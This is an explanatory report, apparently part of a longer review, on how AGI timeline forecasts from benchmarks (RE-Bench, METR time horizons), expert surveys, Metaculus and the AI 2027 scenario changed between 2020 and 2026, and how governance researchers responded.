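### RE-Bench and the time horizon

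METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, ran two studies that did not rely on developers' own scores. The first, *RE-Bench* (2024), compares AI systems with human experts at AI research engineering, which makes it directly relevant to the software feedback loop. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip, or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of about eight hours each, and gave the same tasks to AI agents built on an early version of o1 and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

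With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the humans. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas very quickly but gained much less from extra time than the humans did. AI research projects usually take weeks or months, so in late 2024 the humans were still better over the timescales that matter most for research.

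METR's second study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), tested how long a task AI can complete. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The tasks took people from a few seconds to many hours. The researchers ran 13 models released since 2019 on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each, showing how its success rate fell as the human time rose. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50% success. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and the model itself may finish much faster.

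The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from February 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period, and possibly faster in 2024. If the trend continued, within about five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged several limits. A model that fails half the time is not much use without supervision, and at an 80% success rate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes. The tasks also had clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas most real jobs involve vague instructions and other people. The workers who were timed were mostly new to the code. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "one-hour task" on METR's scale may therefore take an experienced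 employee only a few minutes.

The study still gave people without access to a company's internal results a trend they could examine and extend. It also made the December scores look less sudden, because the horizon had been rising long before OpenAI built a reasoning model.

### Where these tests stand in 2026

All these scores are now out of date. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per task. The o3 preview scored 87.5% at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. Scores on GPQA Diamond already left little room for improvement in 2024.

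FrontierMath had more errors than Epoch AI first thought. At launch, Epoch estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The Tier 4 problems are harder than any in the set OpenAI used for o3. The press outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

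SWE-bench Verified has proved the least reliable of these benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it no longer considers the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability.

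METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, much faster than the original estimate of every seven months. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range the best models had reached.

Disputes over test conditions have continued. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (September 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several published figures around Astra's launch, including scores for competing models. OpenAI replied that such changes between draft and final versions were normal. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with software features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models.

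### What governance researchers drew from the method

The EU's AI Act sets a training computation threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one of 10²⁶. Such thresholds made sense while a model's ability depended mainly on its training, but a reasoning model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses after training.

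Ord estimates the size of the problem by assuming, as a rule of thumb, that using ten times as much computing per question improves performance as much as a pre-training run about 5 times larger. Earlier research suggested that the figure is often between 3 and 10. A company could train a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and then use 10,000 times the normal computing on an important question. Because 10,000 is 10⁴, the model would perform as if its training run had been about 5⁴, or 625, times larger. That is over 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds, although the actual training run would be below them.

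Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving well before a 10,000-fold increase in computing. But he points to ARC Prize's chart, where o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model and was still improving. His argument depends only on models becoming more capable when they use more computing to answer a question, and ARC Prize's tests support this even without the FrontierMath results.

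Counting the computing used to run a model would not easily fix the threshold, because the same model might fall below it in a homework app and above it when a laboratory spends a million dollars on one question. Regulators would have to monitor how people use a model, which is harder than keeping a list of large models. Ord considers a lower threshold for models trained to reason, but thinks it would be complicated and less clear-cut.

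AGI could also arrive less abruptly if models need a lot of computing each time they are used. A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it, and Amodei had estimated millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing, the company can run only 1% as many, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" would start out much smaller. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them. Stealing a model would also be less valuable, since the thief would still have to pay to run it.

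Ord is more worried about companies using this computing internally, to train the next model. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It began with random play and searched through possible moves to find better ones than it would have picked without searching. DeepMind then trained it to predict the result of that search, which improved the moves it picked without searching, and repeated the cycle. After three days it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

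A company might do the same with a language model by letting it think for a long time, training a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking, and repeating the process. Nobody knew whether this would work outside subjects with checkable answers, and Ord lists many ways it could stall. If it worked, it would be a form of the software feedback loop, and AGI could arrive sooner.

It could also happen out of public view. Such a training run would exceed the EU's threshold, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the company deploys the model in the EU. The public and legislators could not try the best systems, so they would have less reason to prepare. He therefore recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current internal models can do and what they plan to build next.

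These two possibilities have nearly opposite implications for governance. Ord did not claim to know which would dominate, and called his analysis a starting point. The idea that thresholds are not enough has since become common. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training computation is still useful for a first screening, but regulators also need ways to govern models while they run. It sorts the candidate tools into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each one is to working. It also criticizes the engineers who design such tools for rarely saying which rules the tools would serve, and the people who propose the rules for paying little attention to what the tools can do.

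## Did independent forecasts move at the same time?

Independent forecasters shortened their AGI timelines mostly before the company heads made their statements in 2024 and 2025. In 2020 the median forecaster on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By March 2023, eighteen months before Altman wrote of "a few thousand days", the expected wait was about ten years. The Metaculus date moved about another year earlier around January 2025, when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all predicted AGI within five years. Over the following year, forecasters pushed it back by more than three years.

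AI researchers had also shortened their timelines by 2023. But researchers and forecasters disagreed with one another by decades, and some gave very different dates when the question changed slightly.

### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports its best-known results, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

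The 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, put the 50% date 13 years later than the 2023 survey did. The questions were nearly identical in both years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording cannot account for the change. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. This is very odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought about the question very carefully.

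Another survey answer gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers gave about a 25% chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These can't both be right, because AI research is one of the tasks. It is also the most important job on the list for anyone worried about the software feedback loop.

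AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging the task and occupation questions, and showing how widely individual answers vary instead of a single average line. That seems sensible, because forecasts from the two questions differ by 69 years, far more than the average has moved since the surveys began.

The respondents have also been too cautious about specific skills. In 2022, they thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023, they changed this to 2025, though AI could perhaps already do it by 2023, according to 80,000 Hours.

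AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives 2042 as the new 50% date for high-level machine intelligence, five years earlier than in 2023. The 50% date for full automation of occupations was 2098, so the puzzling gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years.

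Respondents to the December 2024 survey answered after Altman's September post and Amodei's October essay, but before the January interviews. Their forecast date for AGI moved five years closer in 14 months, compared with 12 or 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Company heads may have influenced that earlier move too. In the months before the 2023 survey, Hassabis said that AGI could be a few years away, perhaps within a decade, and Amodei said that something much like it could come in two to three years. Because the December 2024 results went unpublished for so long, governance researchers writing in 2025 had to rely on the 2023 figures, which made AGI look further away than AI researchers by then believed.

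Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, which left 1,580 usable responses. AI Impacts drew its list from authors at six conferences and journals. The leading companies now publish less in these venues than they used to, so their staff are probably under-represented. This makes the survey more independent of the companies, but it also leaves out many of the people who know most about the newest models.

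For a panel report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, asked instead how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This figure doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, though critics of short timelines often cite it. A respondent could believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect someone to have that idea by 2032. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. For example, some might have considered the reinforcement learning behind o1, which was new in 2024, to be more scaling, and others the missing idea.

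### What skilled forecasters expected

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting political and economic events, to debate with specialists over several months.

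Using a definition of AGI like Metaculus's, 33 of the superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of it arriving by about 2047. The superforecasters also estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, giving a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A curve through those points crosses 50% in 2081, a date people often quote without mentioning Bostrom.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that as participants debated the Bostrom question during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42%, while the specialists' spread roughly tripled. The superforecasters may have converged because they found the best answer, or because they paid more attention to each other than the specialists did. They finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT was released, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of their predictions about the growth of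 training computation have already proved wrong.

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with an outstanding record and a much longer interest in AI, gave a far shorter timeline in January 2023. It put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, and its predicted dates were considerably earlier than in 2022. So this group had also shortened its timeline well before the company leaders made their statements.

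The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AGI using a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

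The condition is easy to overlook. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The date by which the experts think AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050. (This is approximate, since it combines medians from two questions.)

The institute has caused confusion before by asking what panellists will agree on. In an earlier survey, it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. But an expert who was sure that progress would be slow would still answer 25% if she expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

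### A comparison of the groups

80,000 Hours compared the dates by which five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI. These dates are arguably more useful than the medians for deciding whether to prepare, because a one-in-four chance of something so disruptive is already a reason to act. The last column, which is not in the original, shows how far away each date was when the group gave it.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Approximate wait |
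|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | 2 to 3 years |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | 6 years |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | 9 years |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | 25 years |

The leaders' date is the least reliable number in the table. None of the three gave a probability for his January 2025 forecast, so 80,000 Hours had to infer one, and it acknowledges that their definition of AGI is unclear. A 25% chance by 2026 is a fair reading of Amodei's forecast, but it fits Hassabis's less well, since he had said three to five years.

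The dates of the forecasts explain only part of the 21-year spread. Superforecasters who had not seen ChatGPT gave later dates than people who had used it for two years, but forecasts also differed widely before ChatGPT was released. On 31 October 2022, as the tournament ended, the Metaculus median was 2040, meaning forecasters there saw an even chance of AGI by that year. Superforecasters, using the same definition, did not see even a one-in-four chance until 2047.

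The groups that spend the most time on AI gave the shortest timelines. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are already unusually interested in AI, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to forecast it. People who study AI closely may also expect AGI sooner because the evidence supports it. The table is consistent with both explanations, and 80,000 Hours concludes only that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

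### How the Metaculus date moved

Metaculus is the only one of these sources with a continuous record. Forecasters on its main AGI question predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test and tests of robotics, knowledge and programming.

80,000 Hours finds this definition both too strict and too lax. A system that could do any office job would fail if it had no robot body. A system could pass every test and still be unable to work on its own for a week or have an original scientific idea.

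The table gives the median date at various times. The March 2023 value is from Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and the March 2026 value is from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The values for the start of 2025 and January 2026 are from Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Several other values are from stored copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

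| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 17 years |
| March 2023 | About 2033 | 10 years |
| Probably 2024 | November 2031 | 7 to 8 years |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6½ years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 7 years |
| October and November 2025 | June 2033 | 7½ years |
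| January 2026 | November 2033 | 8 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years |

(The entry for 2024 comes from an undated copy of Metaculus' page. It shows 1,421 forecasters, against 1,499 in February 2025, so it is probably a few months older.)

From 2020 to February 2025, the median forecast date for AGI moved about 40 years earlier. Roughly 37 years of that shift had happened by March 2023, 30 of them before the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's products probably caused much of the seven-year drop between October 2022 and March 2023, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those months and anyone could try them. The company leaders' forecasts of 2024 and 2025 came later, so they cannot have caused that drop.

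The median forecast also changed little after the autumn 2024 statements. It was about the end of 2031 earlier in 2024 and July 2031 on 1 January 2025, after Altman's post, Amodei's essay and the announcement of o3.

The best evidence that leaders influenced Metaculus is that its median moved about 15 months earlier, from July 2031 to April 2030, between the start of January and early February 2025. Altman's blog post and Bloomberg interview, Amodei's remarks at Davos and Hassabis's "three to five years" all fall in that period. But DeepSeek also published its own reasoning model then, and people were still assessing o3, so the median alone is not enough to tell which of these caused the change.

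A few dozen enthusiasts who updated after a week of exciting news could also have produced much of the January movement. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and as a rule of thumb, moving the median noticeably takes about as many new forecasts as the square root of the number of forecasters, which is 39 for 1,499 forecasters.

The median forecast kept moving later even after Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started" and OpenAI set a target date in October for an automated AI researcher. This suggests that forecasters were not simply following the company heads. By January 2026 the median was back to about where it had been in March 2023. Forecasters also became less certain. In February 2025 the middle half of their probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038, a range of less than 12 years. At the end of October, according to Metaculus, it ran from October 2028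 to June 2045, a range of nearly 17 years.

A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier and stranger tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median had dropped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, with 747 people having answered. On 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026, and more than twice as many people had answered. The median had therefore moved 11 months later over a period in which the companies made increasingly bold statements. By July 2026 it was August 2028.

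That slippage may have little to do with AI itself. As Leong points out, both questions concern the date when such a system becomes publicly known, which may be later than when it is first built. Someone has to build one system that passes every test on the list and then announce it, and companies have little financial incentive to master one of those tests, the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

### Why timelines grew longer in 2025

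Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says he was very excited by the first reasoning models. He gives several reasons why he and others became less enthusiastic about them during 2025.

Improvements in reasoning mostly did not carry over from mathematics and code to messier work. The new models were much better at proofs but still could not reliably book a flight. Many people had expected the skill to spread further because earlier training in following instructions had carried over surprisingly well.

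Another reason was limited computing power. Wiblin estimated, largely from Toby Ord's analysis, that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Companies could raise thinking time from zero to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it from one minute to a hundred for every ordinary question. The improvement from longer thinking therefore looked like a one-time gain.

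Reinforcement learning also turned out to use computing inefficiently. A model may write hundreds of pages of working and then receive a single piece of information, whether its answer was right, with nothing to show which page contained a mistake. Ord estimates that it might be only a millionth as efficient as learning to predict text.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised his forecast in the same direction. At the start of 2025 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the chance at about 15%.

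The mood had changed again by July 2026, when Wiblin estimated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that his own timeline had shortened by about a year since January. He thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. AI agents that could finish substantial programming projects had arrived at the end of 2025, about a year earlier than he might have guessed. He also partly withdrew his argument about cost. Redwood Research had found that on METR's tasks, using AI continued to cost around 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks grew longer. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks.

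### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read forecast of that year, tells the story of a fictional company that automates AI research during 2027. The story draws on a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company as well as the best engineer there, but faster and more cheaply.

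The team estimated this date in two ways. The simpler method extended METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, until it reached the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. The other started from a forecast of when AI would reach the top of the scale on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, and added time for what RE-Bench leaves out, such as very large programs and projects whose results take weeks to appear. The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

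Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong, and he put AGI a year later. The authors later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still think AGI will probably arrive after 2027. Many readers nonetheless took the year in the title as the prediction.

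The main criticism, which appeared in June 2025, was about the shape of the curve. In one heavily weighted version of the time-horizon method, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 months, then 4.05, and the total never exceeds 50 months however many doublings are added. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years whether AI can currently manage tasks of an hour or of a second, so the forecast hardly extrapolates from what AI can do today.

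The authors conceded some mistakes and corrected the model, but defended the curve. They argued that people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI able to do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and the horizon must at some point shoot upwards. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends, but it doesn't establish when, and the short dates depended on the bend starting early. The faster doubling that METR later reported for the period since 2024 fits a bending curve and a single change of speed equally well.

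Lifland moved his AGI median to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections. In December the team released a new model that accounted for good ideas becoming harder to find as AI advances, which *r* also measures. AI might then need to do a lot of research just to keep progress at its old pace. Wiblin reports that this factor alone made the team's forecast dates one to two years later. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague moved their dates earlier again.

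Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, and over the next seven months it moved to 2031 and then to 2033. He attributed the changes to RE-Bench scores, the output of the team's model and corrections to it. He did not mention anything Altman, Amodei or Hassabis had said.

### How independent were the forecasters?

Forecasts that look separate sometimes come from the same people. Lifland helps lead Samotsvety and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the two are not fully independent evidence for a short timeline. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI.

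Researchers' views also varied with their employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers may know something the academics don't, or optimists may be more likely to take jobs there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a milder form of this selection problem in all expert surveys, since people who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to become AI researchers.

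Forecasters also share data. *AI 2027*, Greenblatt and Wiblin all rely on METR's measurements. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, all three will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

Forecasters still draw different conclusions from the same data. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people about how AI would score on various tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* later found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the scores about as well as people with longer timelines. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with Lifland mainly about what high scores mean. Erdil thinks a model can do brilliantly on tests and still be far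 from replacing people at work, so more test results won't easily settle their disagreement.

Forecasters have probably relied more on the companies for evidence since 2025. They lengthened their timelines that year largely because of things outsiders could observe, such as agents that failed at ordinary errands. Wiblin gave five reasons for shortening his timeline in 2026. Two rest on Anthropic's reports about how much AI speeds up its research and about a sudden jump in the abilities of its model Mythos. A third, the growth in AI revenue, also rests largely on company figures. METR's chart might once have provided a check, but the best models have reached the top of its scale.

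## What did governance researchers take up again, and in what order?

Governance researchers began studying the intelligence explosion again in mid-2024, shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Most of their work appeared between January and April 2025. Long papers and new organisations take months to prepare, so publication dates make the revival look more sudden than it was.

### June 2024 to February 2025

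The first widely read text of the revival was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He asked what would follow if AI companies automated their own research within a few years. He expected the US government to become deeply involved in the leading project, and wrote at length about keeping the project's secrets from China.

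The research group Forethought began work at about the same time, but its founders, Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, did not announce it until 11 March 2025. It grew out of shared drafts and a series of seminars. Davidson was continuing his earlier work rather than returning to it, as he had already studied how fast an intelligence explosion might go while at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

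Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on "AGI readiness", announced his departure on 23 October 2024 (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). In 2015, he had found the policy chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* too abstract. On leaving OpenAI, he said that neither the company, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said he wanted to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside" (Futurism, *The world is also not ready*).

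OpenAI then broke up his team and moved its work to other teams. A colleague who resigned afterwards had worked there on digital sentience, among other subjects, and also hoped to do more from outside the company. So some research on post-AGI questions had continued inside a leading AI company while most governance researchers were busy with current models.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, appeared on 29 January 2025. Hassabis had said six days earlier that AGI was probably three to five years away, but the paper appeared too soon afterwards to have been a response. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, governments, economies and cultures may need human participation less and less, and people would then voluntarily hand over influence a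 little at a time. For example, a company that insists on human managers might lose its customers to one that does not.

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US military, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They asked what the American government should plan for if AGI is possible but nobody knows when it will come. Their five problems are the sudden emergence of a decisive weapon, a broader shift in national power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability while countries compete to build AGI first.

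### March and April 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* came out in early March. Its authors were Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They asked how rival states could stop one another from rushing to build superintelligence. Their main answer was deterrence by sabotage, in which a country can threaten to disable a rival's project if it sees the project getting dangerously close.

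Forethought launched publicly next, on 11 March. Its agenda was broader than national security and deliberately stranger. One part was preparation for an intelligence explosion, including the rights of digital beings and control of automated armies. The founders also wanted to study what a really good future would look like, because they thought earlier work had focused too much on avoiding catastrophe. They planned to stay small and write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government.

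When Forethought launched, it had enough funding from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026, and it was looking for another $1 million to $2 million. It later reported that it had raised $5.2 million in twelve months. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) had both recommended it to donors. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, its supporters include Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. The page also presents the group as a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute and two other research teams that no longer exist.

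80,000 Hours, the careers-advice nonprofit, changed its strategy on 20 March. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was a limited window in which to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and still did. It would now put nearly all its new effort into AI, and readers could not expect new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future.

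The announcement dismayed some readers. One commenter argued that if AGI was five years away, the world needed experienced people working on nuclear weapons and pandemics now, whether or not they believed in short timelines. A staff member replied that such work could still qualify, because the test was "How much does this work help make AI go better?" This answers part of the complaint, though someone who wanted to work on malaria would have less reason to visit the site. Forethought says 80,000 Hours later named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems.

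In April Google DeepMind advertised for a scientist to study what comes after AGI. The main questions in the advertisement, *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, were how AGI might lead to superintelligence, whether machines could be conscious, and what AGI would do to "the foundations of human society". 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* remarked that none of the leading AI companies had presented evidence that they were about to reach AGI.

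Google DeepMind kept recruiting after that one vacancy. Its *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026) describes a team with a mandate to "map the post-AGI future", and in June 2026 the company was looking for social scientists with experience in subjects such as law and political institutions.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published on the day the organization launched, contains the fullest argument of the revival. In it, MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

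To illustrate this, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and first test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts some seven months and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and far riskier decision.

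Faster technological progress would cause trouble because human thought, elections and official procedures would stay roughly as slow as they are now. If everything sped up equally, nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also mention that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings 15 days ahead, a rule that may have delayed the first Covid vaccine. If technology moved ten times faster, it would advance as much during that 15-day wait as it does now in five months.

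### How fast would AI research effort grow?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to do the same work. They then estimate how fast that effort would be growing when it equals the effort of all human researchers, a point they call parity. The estimate multiplies two trends:

1. AI systems of a given quality get about 10 times cheaper to run each year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.
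2. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year. The stock of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, and a second estimate based on company revenue gives about 2.7.

Ten times 2.5 is 25, so a year later there could be 25 times as many copies of the same kind of AI researcher. An AI workforce equivalent to 10,000 people would be equivalent to 250,000 after one year and over 6 million after two. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

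The chip estimate seems fairly solid, but the tenfold efficiency gain is less certain. GPT-3.5's price fell 500-fold in a bit over two years, or closer to 15-fold a year, but part of that fall presumably came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins rather than from models that need less computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer theoretical support, linking the cost of running a model to the effort that goes into training it. One of the two results they cite suggests that training must improve fourfold to halve the running cost. Since training improves about tenfold a year, running costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and the 25 would become about 8.

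Even eightfold growth would be extraordinary. The main figure of 25 excludes Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold yearly gain from improvements after training. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that including it would raise the figure to 75.

They also say that AI research effort is growing "600 times faster" than human research effort. They get this number by treating 25-fold growth as a 2,400% increase and dividing by 4%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the length of the period measured, as the table shows for the same two growth rates.

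| Period | Increase in AI research effort | Increase in human researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 31% | 0.33% | About 94 |
| One year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 |
| Two years | 62,400% | 8.16% | About 7,600 |

The rows all describe the same world. The ratio rises because AI growth compounds quickly, and there is no particular reason to prefer a year.

Comparing logarithms avoids the problem. The natural logarithm of 25 is about 3.22 and that of 1.04 is about 0.039, so AI research effort is growing about 82 times as fast, whatever period is used. AI research effort would double about every 11 weeks, and the number of human researchers about every 18 years. The figure of 82 is a better summary, but the mistake, if it is one, has little effect on the paper's later steps, because they use the growth rates themselves and not the ratio between them.

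### From research effort to technology

More researchers do not produce proportionally more inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore use an equation from growth economics:

Growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only 68%. The exponent 2.4 accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find, so when technology is twice as advanced, the same researchers produce growth less than a fifth as fast.

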